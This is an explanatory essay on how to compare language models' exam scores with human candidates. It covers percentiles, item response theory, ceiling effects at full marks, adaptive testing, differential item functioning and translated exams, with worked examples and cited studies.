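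A percentile calculated from published averages can also be wrong if the standard deviation doesn't describe students' total scores. In *Comparison of the Performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4*, GPT-4 answered 85% of questions from German medical licensing exams correctly. Students averaged 76%, with a reported standard deviation of 18%. That 18% appears to describe how much the questions varied in difficulty, not how much the students varied in ability. Using it to calculate a percentile would put GPT-4 half a standard deviation above the average student, at the 69th percentile. If students' total scores had a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, GPT-4 would be at the 87th percentile.

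The least informative comparisons are often with people paid to answer benchmark questions. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, examine the claim that models had overtaken people on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks. For some of the human scores behind that claim, they couldn't find out how many people took part, how they were recruited, or how much their scores varied. Another claim of superhuman performance, on image classification, relied on a single person's score.

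Paid participants can still provide a useful comparison. Cowley and colleagues note that online workers have accurately reproduced many classic psychology experiments, as long as the researchers screened out people who weren't paying attention. They recommend including a few easy questions with clear answers to identify these people, and piloting the test to check that participants understand it. They also advise giving people and models the same questions, and deciding beforehand whether to compare the model with novices or experts. A model that beats distracted novices at a legal task may still be far worse than a lawyer.

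### What to report with a percentile

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' knowledge of chemistry and biology, includes a checklist for human comparisons that works equally well for exams. Under this checklist, developers should state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how they were recruited. They should also describe what resources the participants could use and any differences between the human test and the model's. They should justify any summary of human performance that is neither the mean nor the same measure as the model's score. For example, a developer who compared a model's average score with the lowest human score would have to explain why.

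The standard doesn't require a human comparison in every case. Developers who leave one out should explain why it wasn't appropriate or feasible, and offer another reference point, such as expert judgement or the scores of earlier models. Doing this is better than reporting a percentile from a badly chosen group. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found noticeable gaps, some of which developers could close by copying one another's best practices.

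An exam percentile needs a few more details, because the tester usually takes the human scores from a table that someone else compiled. A complete claim should state:

- the model and version, the edition of the exam, and the date of the test
- the score itself, the number of runs, and who marked any written answers
- the exam sitting that the human scores come from, and whether they include repeat candidates or only those who passed
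- whether the percentile comes from an official table, an unofficial chart or an estimate, with the calculation if it is an estimate
- any important differences in conditions, such as time limits or missing questions
- a range for the score and the matching range of percentiles

The edition matters particularly for the bar exam. According to FindLaw, the NextGen exam was due to start replacing the current one in ten jurisdictions in July 2026, with the rollout continuing until February 2028. Percentile tables for the old exam don't apply to scores from the new one.

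For GPT-4, a short claim of this kind might read: "GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam in early 2023. Two of the researchers marked its essays, knowing that a model had written them. The score is at about the 66th percentile of everyone who sat the exam in July 2023, including repeat candidates, estimated from the official distribution. An error of 10 points either way would put it between the 55th and 77th percentiles."

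## Placing a model on the human ability scale

A percentile table works only for a language model that took the same exam paper as the people in the table, or an equated one. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models behind many large exams, uses answers to individual questions instead of total scores. Exam boards use people's answers to estimate how hard each question is. With those difficulty estimates, a tester can place a language model on the same ability scale as people, even if it answers only some of the questions.

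### From one parameter to three

The simplest version is the one-parameter model, also called the Rasch model. It gives the probability P that a candidate answers a question correctly:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(b − θ))

Here θ (theta) is the candidate's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Ability and difficulty share one scale, on which the abilities of the human reference group usually have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A candidate whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If Mina's ability is 1, she has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2.

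Some questions separate strong candidates from weak ones better than others do. The two-parameter model therefore adds the question's discrimination, a, which controls how steeply the chance of success rises with ability:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(a(b − θ)))

On a question with difficulty 0 and discrimination 2, Mina has an 88% chance of answering correctly, and someone as far below average as she is above it has a 12% chance. If the discrimination is only 0.5, their chances are 62% and 38%, so a right answer is much weaker evidence of ability.

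Neither version suits multiple-choice questions, because a candidate who knows nothing can still guess. The three-parameter model adds c, the chance that a candidate of very low ability gets the question right:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(a(b − θ)))

For questions with four options, c is often near 0.25, though exam boards estimate it from real answers. Some exams multiply a by 1.7, which only changes its units.

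### Estimating a model's ability

After estimating a, b and c for each question from people's answers, the tester finds the ability that makes the language model's answers most likely. Suppose a language model answers three questions of difficulty −1, 0 and 1, and gets the first two right and the third wrong. Under the one-parameter model, a candidate with an ability of 0 would produce those answers 27% of the time, compared with 32% for an ability of 1 and 23% for an ability of 2. The probability is highest at an ability of about 0.8, which is the language model's estimated ability. This method, called maximum likelihood, assumes that the questions are as hard for the language model as for people of the same ability.

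Two language models with the same raw score can get different ability estimates, but not under the one-parameter model if they answered the same questions, because that model uses only the number of right answers. *PATCH! Psychometrics-AssisTed BenCHmarking of Large Language Models against Human Populations* (Fang, Oberski and Nguyen, 2025, the latest version of a 2024 paper) gives the example of one easy question and two hard ones, and says that getting both hard ones right implies more ability than getting the easy one and a hard one right. That may be true of candidates who took different tests, but the one-parameter model gives the same ability to any two candidates who faced all three questions and got two right.

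In the two-parameter model, it matters which questions a candidate got right, because those with higher discrimination count for more. Suppose that a paper has 20 questions, all of difficulty 0. Ten have a discrimination of 1.5 and ten have 0.5:

| | Right, of the ten at 1.5 | Right, of the ten at 0.5 | Raw score | Ability | Percentile, if ability is normally distributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
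| Model A | 9 | 5 | 14 | 1.17 | 88th |
| Model B | 5 | 9 | 14 | 0.33 | 63rd |

The three-parameter model also accounts for guessing. A person of average ability has about a 45% chance of correctly answering a four-option question with difficulty 1 and discrimination 1, and about two-fifths of those correct answers would be guesses. A candidate who misses easy questions therefore gets little credit for answering a hard one correctly. In Fang and colleagues' example, if all three questions were equally discriminating and equally easy to guess, the candidate who got both hard questions right would receive a slightly *lower* ability estimate.

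Brazil's national university entrance exam, the ENEM, is a good place to see this with real models, because the education authority scores it with the three-parameter model and releases the values for each question. Taschetto and Fileto, in *Evaluating Large Language Models through Multidimensional Item Response Theory*, used the questions from 2022 and 2023 to test ten models. They estimated an overall ability from the official values, then fitted a second model to candidates' answers to get a separate ability for each of the exam's four subject areas. Six of the ten show what can happen:

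| Model | Correct overall | Overall ability | Correct in maths | Maths ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 91.7% | 2.25 | 80.0% | 2.34 |
| o3-mini | 90.5% | 2.24 | 84.1% | 2.37 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 75.4% | 1.27 | 68.2% | 1.69 |
| GPT-4o | 74.9% | 1.73 | 29.5% | −0.42 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.1% | 0.74 | 31.8% | −0.62 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 52.5% | 0.74 | 27.3% | 0.80 |

Taschetto and Fileto's main finding is that similar accuracies can hide gaps of more than one standard deviation. DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o were half a percentage point apart overall, but 2.1 standard deviations apart in maths. That gap is real, but reporting accuracy by subject would have revealed it without IRT, since the two models got 68.2% and 29.5% of the maths questions right.

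The overall abilities are better evidence that the method adds information beyond accuracy. GPT-4o answered slightly fewer questions correctly than DeepSeek R1, but its ability was almost half a standard deviation higher. The two Llama models had the same ability even though their accuracy differed by more than 5 percentage points.

In maths, Llama 4 Scout got 12 of 44 questions right and GPT-4o got 13, yet Scout's estimated ability was 1.2 standard deviations higher. ENEM questions have five options, so random guessing would get about nine right. With scores this close to chance, the estimate depends on a few answers that may have been lucky, so it is weak evidence that Scout was better at maths.

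### How certain is a model's lead over people?

An ability estimate has a standard error, which can determine whether a model has really outperformed a group of people. Fang and colleagues tested this with TIMSS, an international study of pupils' mathematics and science. In 2011, 56 countries and regions each tested about 4,000 eighth-graders from a random sample of about 150 schools. The organisers later released 88 of the mathematics questions: 48 multiple-choice, 30 open questions marked right or wrong, and 10 open questions with partial credit.

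Over a third of the questions include pictures, so the researchers chose four models that could read images: GPT-4V, Gemini-Pro-Vision, Qwen-VL-Plus and Qwen-VL-Max. Each model took the test with 11 versions of the prompt, with small differences such as the order of bullet points. The researchers marked the answers by hand with the official scoring guide. They then estimated each language model's ability once per prompt version, using the three-parameter model for multiple-choice questions, the two-parameter model for right-or-wrong open questions, and an extension of the two-parameter model for questions with partial credit. They averaged the 11 estimates, giving more weight to the more precise ones.

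GPT-4V came first whichever way Fang and colleagues scored the test, with South Korea's pupils second. When they used percentages of correct answers, GPT-4V's lead was statistically significant. If there were no real difference, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 100 times. When they used IRT, the 95% confidence intervals overlapped, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in four. They conclude that GPT-4V shared first place with South Korea, Singapore and Chinese Taipei, "rejecting super-human performance".

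That conclusion is a little too strong, because failing to find a significant difference doesn't show that two groups are equal. "Super-human" also overstates what it means to beat a national average, since a model level with the average South Korean pupil would still do worse than roughly half of South Korean pupils.

The intervals for the models are probably too narrow under either method. The 11 sets of answers came from one model on the same 88 questions, and repeated queries don't create independent respondents, as *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out. In the extreme case where all 11 sets were identical, treating them as independent would shrink the standard error to 1/√11, or about 30%, of its proper size. With wider intervals, the IRT result would be even less conclusive, and the percentage result might no longer be significant.

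The scoring method had less effect on the order. Most positions changed little under IRT, though Hungary fell five places and Qwen-VL-Max and Gemini-Pro-Vision both moved ahead of Russia. Fang and colleagues attribute this stability to the quality of TIMSS questions, which had already passed trials with pupils. They expect bigger changes on a benchmark whose questions vary in quality.

The method also needs a test with published questions, either human answers or question values, and a clearly defined population. Fang and colleagues know of only two school tests, TIMSS and its sister reading study PIRLS, that meet these conditions without a formal agreement with the organisers. The ENEM seems to qualify as well, although its candidates choose to sit it and aren't a random sample of young Brazilians.

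Researchers have since done something similar with NAEP, a test that the US government gives to national samples of pupils. *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) used 489 questions to place 11 models on the pupils' ability scale. Strong general-purpose models beat the average pupil in grades 4, 8 and 12. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) put those results between the 95th and 99th percentiles. A model that scores this high may give very few wrong answers, which makes its ability harder to estimate.

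### What happens at full marks

Suppose that a paper has 20 questions, all of difficulty 0. In the one-parameter model, the maximum-likelihood estimate is then simply the natural logarithm of right answers divided by wrong ones:

θ = ln(right / wrong)

| Right answers | Ability | Standard error | Percentile, if ability is normally distributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 50th |
| 15 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 86th |
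| 18 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 99th |
| 19 | 2.9 | 1.0 | Above the 99th |
| 20 | No finite estimate | None | Unknown |

Going from 18 right answers to 19 raises the ability estimate by more than 0.7 and also increases the standard error. At 20, the formula divides by zero, because every increase in ability makes full marks more likely and so no value fits best. A candidate with an ability of 3 would get all 20 right 38% of the time, one with an ability of 5 would do so 87% of the time, and one with an ability of 10 would do so nearly always.

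Full marks still put a lower limit on the model's ability, but not an upper one. Someone with an ability of 1.8, roughly the 97th percentile, would get all 20 questions right only 5% of the time, so we can be fairly confident that the model's ability is higher than that.

Software can produce a number anyway, in one of two common ways. One is to set a maximum. *PISA-BENCH* (Haller, Barth and colleagues, 2025) did this with 122 picture-based questions from PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds. The researchers could find official difficulty values for only some of the questions, and for those they used the one-parameter model and limited ability to between −3 and 3, or about 200 to 800 points on the PISA scale. GPT-4o got every available reading question right and so received 800. With limits of −4 and 4, the same answers would have earned it about 900.

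Haller and colleagues warn that their PISA scores are only rough indications, and the mathematics results illustrate the problem. The smallest model, with 256 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), averaged 481 points across six languages. This was close to the 2022 average of 485 for pupils in the comparison countries, and 76 points higher than the score of a model from the same family with over eight times as many parameters. Such chance results are likely when there are few questions. The researchers also used GPT-4o to reword questions and add missing answer options, so the official difficulty ratings may not fit the versions given to the models.

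The other way is to assume a distribution of ability before seeing the answers, then combine the two. Taschetto and Fileto follow Brazil's education authority in assuming a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This gave o3, which answered every human sciences question correctly, a finite ability estimate of 2.79 in that subject. On the 20-question paper, the same assumption puts the most probable ability for full marks at about 2.1. With the same answers, doubling the assumed standard deviation raises it to 3.2.

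This assumption is reasonable for a human candidate, because almost nobody has an ability of 5. It is harder to defend for a model, which doesn't come from the human population and might have an ability far above the human range.

No scoring method can separate candidates who get every answer right, because their answer sheets are identical. In a simulation, *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) compared IRT with a scale that has a fixed top, while making the candidates stronger until a quarter of them had full marks. Among the top 20% of candidates, the correlation between estimated and true rank fell from about 0.54 to 0.28, with almost no difference between the two scales.

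### Claude's full marks in South Korea

The ceiling effect is now a practical problem on national exams. In Jung's November 2026 trial of South Korea's university entrance exam, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly answered all 28 English reading questions and all 46 mathematics questions from the common section and three electives. Even if the exam board published a difficulty value for each question, maximum likelihood would give no finite ability estimate for Claude.

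The 74 right answers do limit how often Claude is likely to be wrong. If it had a 96% chance on each question, it would get all 74 right about 5% of the time:

0.96⁷⁴ ≈ 0.05

A cautious reading of the result is therefore a success rate of at least 96% on similar questions. The lower limit is about 94% for mathematics alone, which had 46 questions, and about 90% for English reading. These figures are based on the assumption that the questions are independent and equally hard, and they apply only to the conditions of this trial.

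Jung acknowledges that those conditions were loose. Claude used Python to check its answers to two probability questions, which candidates can't do. The trial left out the English listening section, so there was no complete English mark. There is also no human total to compare with 74, because candidates sit only one of the three mathematics electives. Jung doesn't report whether the models could search the web.

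The other results came from the free versions of Perplexity and ChatGPT, and some of the lost marks had little to do with mathematics or English. Perplexity got 71 questions right and one wrong, and left two blank because it couldn't reliably read a chart or graph from the PDF. ChatGPT got all 28 English questions right but only 32 of the 46 in mathematics, and marked 12 as unconfirmed. The trial is weak evidence about which model is best, because the settings and use of tools differed, but much better evidence that a leading model can now answer every written question on these papers.

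A model's percentile for full marks depends on how the tester treats ties. If 2% of candidates also get full marks, counting none of them as below the model puts it at the 98th percentile, counting half puts it at the 99th, and counting all puts it at the 100th.

If a model gets full marks on an exam and 2% of candidates do too, it is at the 98th percentile with none of the ties counted. If the exam had been easier and 10% of candidates had got full marks, the same score would put the model at only the 90th percentile. Neither percentile shows where the model would rank among the people tied with it, and it might be the weakest of them or better than all of them. "Full marks, which 2% of candidates also achieved" is more useful than a percentile because it gives readers the size of the tie.

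Full marks also limit comparisons over time. If next year's Claude gets every question right too, the result will show that it isn't much worse, but not whether it has improved.

### Harder papers and adaptive tests

Harder questions may show which of two models with full marks on an exam is stronger. If 20 questions have a difficulty of 3, a candidate with an ability of 3 will get about half of them right, and the standard error will be back to 0.4.

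Finding where that model stands among people is more difficult. To put a harder exam on the original scale, a board needs anchor items or people who sat both exams. It also needs people's answers to work out how hard the new questions are, and most people will get them wrong. In the one-parameter model, an average candidate has only a 5% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 3. That candidate's answer gives less than a fifth as much information about the question's difficulty as an answer to an average question would, so the board needs over five times as many such answers to estimate the difficulty equally well, and more still if candidates guess.

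At very high abilities, there are no people to compare a model with. If ability is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, about one person in 3.5 million has an ability above 5, so an exam with half a million candidates would usually have none. If a tester estimated one model's ability at 5 and another's at 6, the difference might be useful for comparing the models, but both would rank above everyone who sat the exam.

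As *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) explains, an adaptive test re-estimates the candidate's ability after every answer and picks the question expected to be most informative at that level. In the one-parameter model, that is the question for which the candidate's chance of answering correctly is closest to 50%. The test ends when the standard error of the ability estimate is small enough. A strong candidate doesn't waste time on easy questions, and candidates who answer different questions are still placed on the same scale.

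Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave 38 models an adaptive test drawn from a secret bank of 2,815 multiple-choice questions from a Chinese national medical exam. The question values came from the answers of over 40,000 medical students. The adaptive test used 37 questions on average, and its ability estimates correlated at 0.988 with those from the whole bank.

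The researchers also report that both tests ranked all 38 models in the same order. This is surprising because some neighbouring models differed by only 0.01 on the full bank, while the adaptive test's standard error was about 0.3, so chance should have swapped several of them. The correlation is more believable, and it shows that the short test can tell weak, middling and strong models apart.

The question bank was too easy to measure the strongest models efficiently. OpenAI's o1 answered 90.7% of the full bank correctly, which put its ability at 2.25, or about the 99th percentile of the students if their abilities are normally distributed. The hardest question had a difficulty of only 1.44, and most were close to 0. A model with an ability of 2.25 has about a 90% chance of answering an average question correctly, so each answer adds little information about its ability. Although the adaptive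 test could choose the hardest questions in the bank, it needed 73 questions for o1, compared with 23 for GPT-3.5.

Zheng and colleagues interpret ability only as an index of performance on this question bank under fixed conditions. They don't claim that models have the same underlying trait as medical students.

Models also provide information that an exam doesn't normally collect from people. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* uses the probability that a model assigns to the correct option, as well as whether it chose that option. Two models may both answer correctly, one with 99% confidence and the other with 60%. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) looks for differences in the written solutions to questions that the leading models answer correctly. Either approach might distinguish two models with full marks. Placing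 them on the human scale would require the same data from people, but a multiple-choice answer sheet doesn't record how sure candidates were or how they reached their answers.

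## Testing whether questions are hard for models in the way they are for people

Placing a language model on the human ability scale assumes that each question is as hard for the model as for people of the same ability. If some questions aren't, a different mix of questions can change the model's rank, even when people find the old and new exams equally hard.

Suppose that an average pupil answers 50% of recall questions and 50% of diagram questions correctly, while a model answers 90% and 50%. Last year's paper had equal numbers of each type, but 80% of this year's questions are recall:

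| | Recall questions | Diagram questions | Last year's paper | This year's paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pupil | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Model | 90% | 50% | 70% | 82% |

The model gains 12 points although neither candidate has changed. If pupils' scores have a standard deviation of 15 on both papers, the model moves from the 91st percentile to the 98th. Equating wouldn't correct this, because it relies on people's scores, and people find the two papers equally hard. Exam boards usually keep the balance of topics steady, which helps, but a board that fixes the number of questions on energy may still let the number of diagrams vary.

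The effect is smaller for models that score highly on every type of question. In *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026), models averaged 99% on recall questions about energy and 91% on conceptual ones. The same change in the mix of questions would raise their score only from 95% to about 97%.

### What measurement invariance requires

A test has measurement invariance if candidates of equal ability have the same chance of each answer, whichever group they belong to:

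P(X = x | θ, G) = P(X = x | θ)

Here X is a candidate's answer, θ is ability, G is the group, and the vertical bar means "given". The groups can differ in average ability. The condition requires only that candidates of equal ability have the same probability of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to.

A question has differential item functioning (DIF) when people from different groups who are equally good at what it tests are not equally likely to answer it correctly. For example, a mathematics question in complicated English has DIF if pupils still learning English do worse on it than native speakers who are equally good at mathematics. There is reason to expect something similar with models. ETS's *How do we evaluate large language models* points out that a critical thinking test may allow for differences in literacy but will probably assume that everyone can count and knows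 north from south. A language model is highly literate but may lack some of those basic skills.

### Testing one question at a time

A lower score on a question isn't enough to show DIF, because one group may simply be weaker. The usual first step is to match candidates on their scores on the other questions. Suppose that 200 people and 120 models take a test, and the tester divides them into two bands:

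| Score on the other questions | People who got this question right | Models that got it right |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 of 100 (40%) | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| High | 80 of 100 (80%) | 72 of 108 (67%) |
| All | 120 of 200 (60%) | 75 of 120 (62.5%) |

The models did slightly better overall, but only because more of them were in the high band. Within each band, people did better. The Mantel–Haenszel method combines the bands into one odds ratio:

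odds ratio = Σ(AD/N) / Σ(BC/N)

In each band, A and B are the numbers of people who answered correctly and incorrectly, C and D are the same counts for models, and N is the total. The result here is 2, so a person's odds of a correct answer are twice those of a model with a similar score. In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (2026), Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues treat a ratio below 1.5 as negligible and a ratio of 2 or more as large, with equivalent limits for ratios below 1.

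Logistic regression does the same job without dividing candidates into bands:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃RG

P is the chance of a correct answer, R is the score on the other questions, and G is 0 for people and 1 for models. If β₂ isn't zero, the question favours one group. In the example above, it would be about −0.69, which halves the models' odds of answering correctly. If β₃ isn't zero, the size or even the direction of the difference between the groups depends on ability. For example, a question might be harder for weak models than for weak pupils, but easier for strong models than for strong pupils.

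Testers can also fit an IRT model to each group separately and compare the difficulty estimates. To put the estimates on one scale, they need anchor items, which are questions they trust to work the same way in both groups. If a question's difficulty still differs between the groups by more than chance would explain, it has DIF.

All three methods compare results on a question with results on the rest of the test, so changing the mix of questions can change the measured DIF even if the model answers each type as well as before. For example, a model might get 90% of recall questions and 50% of diagram questions right in both years. If last year's paper had equal numbers of each, the model's total would be 70%. If people with that total got 70% of each type right, the recall questions would appear to favour the model by 20 points and the diagram questions to favour people by 20. If 80% of this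 year's questions were recall questions, the model's total would rise to 82%. If the matched people got 82% of each type right, the recall questions would appear to favour the model by only 8 points and the diagram questions to favour people by 32.

The methods also can't detect an advantage that is the same on every question. If training on leaked papers made every question easier for a model by the same amount, the model would look like a more able candidate and show no DIF.

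### Testing the whole test and a single candidate

If candidates who do well on one algebra question tend to do well on the others, factor analysis will group those questions under a common factor and give each a loading, which measures how strongly scores on that question depend on the factor. Researchers then check for three increasingly strict kinds of invariance between people and models. Configural invariance requires the same questions to group together for both, and metric invariance also requires equal loadings. Scalar invariance further requires people and models with the same level of the factor to have the same expected score on each question, which is necessary for comparing the two groups' averages.

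A common measure of similarity between two sets of loadings is Tucker's congruence coefficient:

φ = Σxy / √(Σx² × Σy²)

A congruence coefficient (φ) of 1 means the loadings are proportional, and researchers often treat factors as equivalent when φ is 0.95 or more. Lower values can look high without showing much similarity. If the loadings on four questions are 0.8, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.4 for people, and 0.4, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.8 for models, φ is 0.8 even though the patterns are opposite.

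Factor analysis and DIF tests need many models, but a tester often has only one. A person-fit statistic measures how surprising a single candidate's answers are, given the candidate's estimated ability and the difficulties estimated from people. One widely used version is:

fit = (log-likelihood − expected log-likelihood) / standard deviation of the log-likelihood

The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability of the candidate's answers. Suppose a test has four questions, of difficulty −2, −1, 1 and 2. Two candidates each get two right, so the one-parameter model gives both an ability of 0. The first gets the two easy questions right, which someone of that ability would do 41% of the time. The second gets only the two hard ones right, which would happen 0.1% of the time. Their fit statistics are 0.9 and −4.5. Testers are usually suspicious of values below about −2, though that threshold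 is reliable only for tests with many more than four questions.

Person fit is probably the most practical check for someone testing a single model, since it needs only one answer sheet and the question values. It can show that a model's ability estimate is dubious, but not why. It also becomes less useful as the model approaches full marks, because few wrong answers are left that could be surprising. Teachers may also be able to use this sort of analysis to tell chatbots' answer sheets from students'. Zeinfeld and colleagues cite studies that did this with IRT methods, which would be hard if the two groups answered in the same way.

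### Six chatbots are not 120 candidates

Tests for differential item functioning (DIF) usually assume that each answer sheet comes from a different, independent candidate. Researchers can recruit 1,000 pupils, but there aren't 1,000 independently developed language models, and even models from different developers learn from much of the same text.

Repeated runs don't add independent candidates, as with the 11 prompt versions in the TIMSS comparison. Zeinfeld and colleagues collected 20 answer sheets from each of six chatbots, for a total of 120. If two runs of the same chatbot correlate at 0.8 on a question, the effective number of candidates is roughly:

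120 / (1 + 19 × 0.8) ≈ 7

Treating the 120 as independent would make the standard errors about four times too small, so the quirks of one or two chatbots would make some questions appear to have DIF.

The researchers checked for false alarms by repeating the analysis 50 times with random samples of people in place of the chatbots. Logistic regression never flagged a question on one of their two tests, and on the other it mostly flagged questions that barely correlated with the rest of that test. The Mantel–Haenszel method produced scattered false alarms on both. This is a good check of the formulas, but each sample contained different people, so it couldn't reveal errors caused by using repeated responses from the same six chatbots. A stricter version would pick six people and use 20 slightly varied copies of each person's answers.

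*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) shows another way to deal with a small sample. The researchers gave 240 questionnaire items to 25 models from 17 developers. With so few models, factors can easily appear by chance, so the researchers checked whether the same factors appeared in separate halves of the data and when they left out one model family at a time.

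Neither approach determines which models to include, since nobody has agreed on what population they should represent. Half of the chatbots in Zeinfeld's study were older versions and half were new. A question that needs a diagram may show DIF in that group but not in a group of models released a year later.

### Models answering as themselves

The studies most relevant to exam scores compare people with models asked to answer correctly. Zeinfeld and colleagues used a 22-question chemistry test taken by 931 high school students and the 40-question quantitative section of a university entrance exam taken by more than 4,800 people. They gave each test as a PDF to ChatGPT-4o and 5.2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and 3 Pro, and Claude 3.5 and 4.5 Sonnet, and asked for a list of final answers.

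On the chemistry test, the students averaged 71% and the chatbots 76%, but they found different questions hard:

| Chemistry question | Students | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| 6: interpreting a diagram of particles | 92% | 48% |
| 12: what happens when salt dissolves | 56% | 87% |
| 15: gas volumes, with an implied condition | 78% | 37% |
| 16: tracking concentration through several steps | 43% | 92% |
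| 22 | 66% | 24% |

Across all 22 questions, the correlation between the two groups' success rates is about −0.07. Some of the mismatch would occur with any small group of candidates, because each has gaps in their knowledge. For six students picked at random, the expected correlation with the whole student group would be about:

√(0.034 / (0.034 + 0.170/6)) ≈ 0.74

Here 0.034 is the variance between questions in the students' success rates, and 0.170 is the average variance of one student's mark on a question. A correlation of −0.07 is far below 0.74, and having only 22 questions is unlikely to explain the difference.

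Logistic regression flagged ten questions on each test. On the chemistry test, four favoured chatbots and six favoured students. Two chemistry experts studied most of the flagged questions and concluded that the chatbots were good at applying formal rules and avoiding common misconceptions, such as the idea that salt consists of separate atoms. The chatbots had more trouble with diagrams, implied meanings and some long calculations. These explanations are plausible, but the experts knew which group each question favoured and didn't examine any unflagged questions for comparison. The chatbots did very well on question 16, although it too involved several steps.

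The study's Mantel–Haenszel results need care because, on all 20 questions that both methods flagged, the two methods disagreed about which group the question favoured. The eight chemistry questions that Mantel–Haenszel listed as favouring chatbots are exactly the eight on which chatbots had lower success rates than students. The researchers attribute such reversals to the adjustment for ability, but a simpler explanation is that the labels were swapped.

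A single word can cause differential item functioning (DIF). *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) describes a test of relative motion. On one question, 87% of first-year physics students answered correctly, while GPT-5.2 answered incorrectly in 97% of runs. The researchers suspected the word "comoving" in the English translation, so they replaced it with "attached" and used only the results from the new version. Treating the original result as evidence that GPT-5.2 didn't understand relative motion would have been a mistake.

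A larger study with older models found a weak relationship between which questions are hard for people and which are hard for models. In *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) tested 18 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used 549 questions on reading, US history and economics from NAEP, the national test of American pupils, and 504 reading questions from Cambridge exams for people learning English. All were multiple-choice questions with four options.

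The researchers recorded the probability each model gave to every option, not only its final choice. They asked each question four times, with the correct answer in a different position each time, and averaged the results so that a preference for option A wouldn't matter. The models usually put most of their probability on one option, while people's answers were much more divided, so the researchers spread out each model's probabilities to match people's answers as closely as possible. They fitted this adjustment to the same questions they used for the test, so the results are a best case.

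Correlations between a model's probability for the correct answer and the share of people who chose it were highest on the easiest Cambridge questions, ranging from 0.32 to 0.56. Even at 0.56, the model's probabilities account for less than a third of the variation in difficulty between questions. Most other correlations were weaker, and they weren't consistently higher for larger models. On some history questions for fourth-graders, certain models gave the correct answer a higher probability when people found the question harder.

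Models also didn't tend to choose the same wrong answers as people. Almost no model matched people's choices better than a simple rule that gave every correct answer the same probability and divided the rest equally among the wrong options.

The evidence supports Säuberli and colleagues' conclusion that these models can't replace pupils when a board tries out new questions. It is less clear that the models answered in a way no individual pupil would. The researchers' upper limit, a correlation close to 1, came from the combined answers of many people. On the chemistry test, a single student's right and wrong answers would correlate with the group's success rates at only about 0.4. A model's probabilities aren't the same as one student's marks, so the two correlations aren't directly comparable. Even so, a correlation of 0.5 doesn't by itself prove that a model is an unusual candidate.

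The relationship can be much stronger on a narrow test. Zhou and colleagues describe an earlier study by Liu and colleagues in which question difficulties estimated from GPT-3.5's answers correlated at 0.83 with those estimated from people's answers. But the typical error was 1.90, on a scale where the real difficulties ran from −2 to 2. That would be a serious error for a board that wanted to set difficulty values without testing pupils. It matters less for invariance if the estimates make every question look too easy by a similar amount, because that could just mean the model is more able.

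### The same questions in another language

Translation is a particular problem when researchers give models an English version of a foreign exam and compare the models' results with those of people who sat the original. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested how translation affects models. They gave 102 models MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems, in 11 languages, and gave 103 models 400 questions from a multilingual version of MMLU in seven languages. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters.

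For each language, the researchers used as anchors the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages. The anchors let them account for the models being weaker overall in some languages than in English. They then tested whether each remaining question was harder or easier than expected.

| | MGSM | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Tested questions with DIF relative to English, on average | 48.3% | 31.8% |
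| Range between languages | 34% to 63% | 21% to 69% |
| Average change in difficulty, in units of the ability scale | 1.14 | 1.50 |

Among the flagged questions on both benchmarks, the average change was equivalent to about 38 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer. Swahili had the most differential item functioning (DIF) on MMLU and tied with Telugu for the most on MGSM.

The percentages leave out the anchors, which the researchers chose for their stability. If none of the anchors had DIF, about 36% and 24% of all questions would have it. The significance tests also treat the models as independent, although the researchers chose them from the top of one public leaderboard, where related models are common. That could have increased the number of flagged questions.

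Dhar and colleagues compared models with themselves, so their results don't show how many questions have DIF between models and people. They do show that a report of a model's exam result is incomplete if it doesn't mention that the model took a translation. Translation can also make a question easier or harder for people, so the safest comparison tests the model in the language the human candidates used.

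### Models imitating or predicting pupils

Other studies examine whether models can stand in for pupils when exam boards develop new questions. Some ask a model to answer as a pupil would, and others ask it to estimate how hard a question is. Both skills differ from answering correctly. A teacher, for example, may find every question easy and still know which ones pupils find hard.

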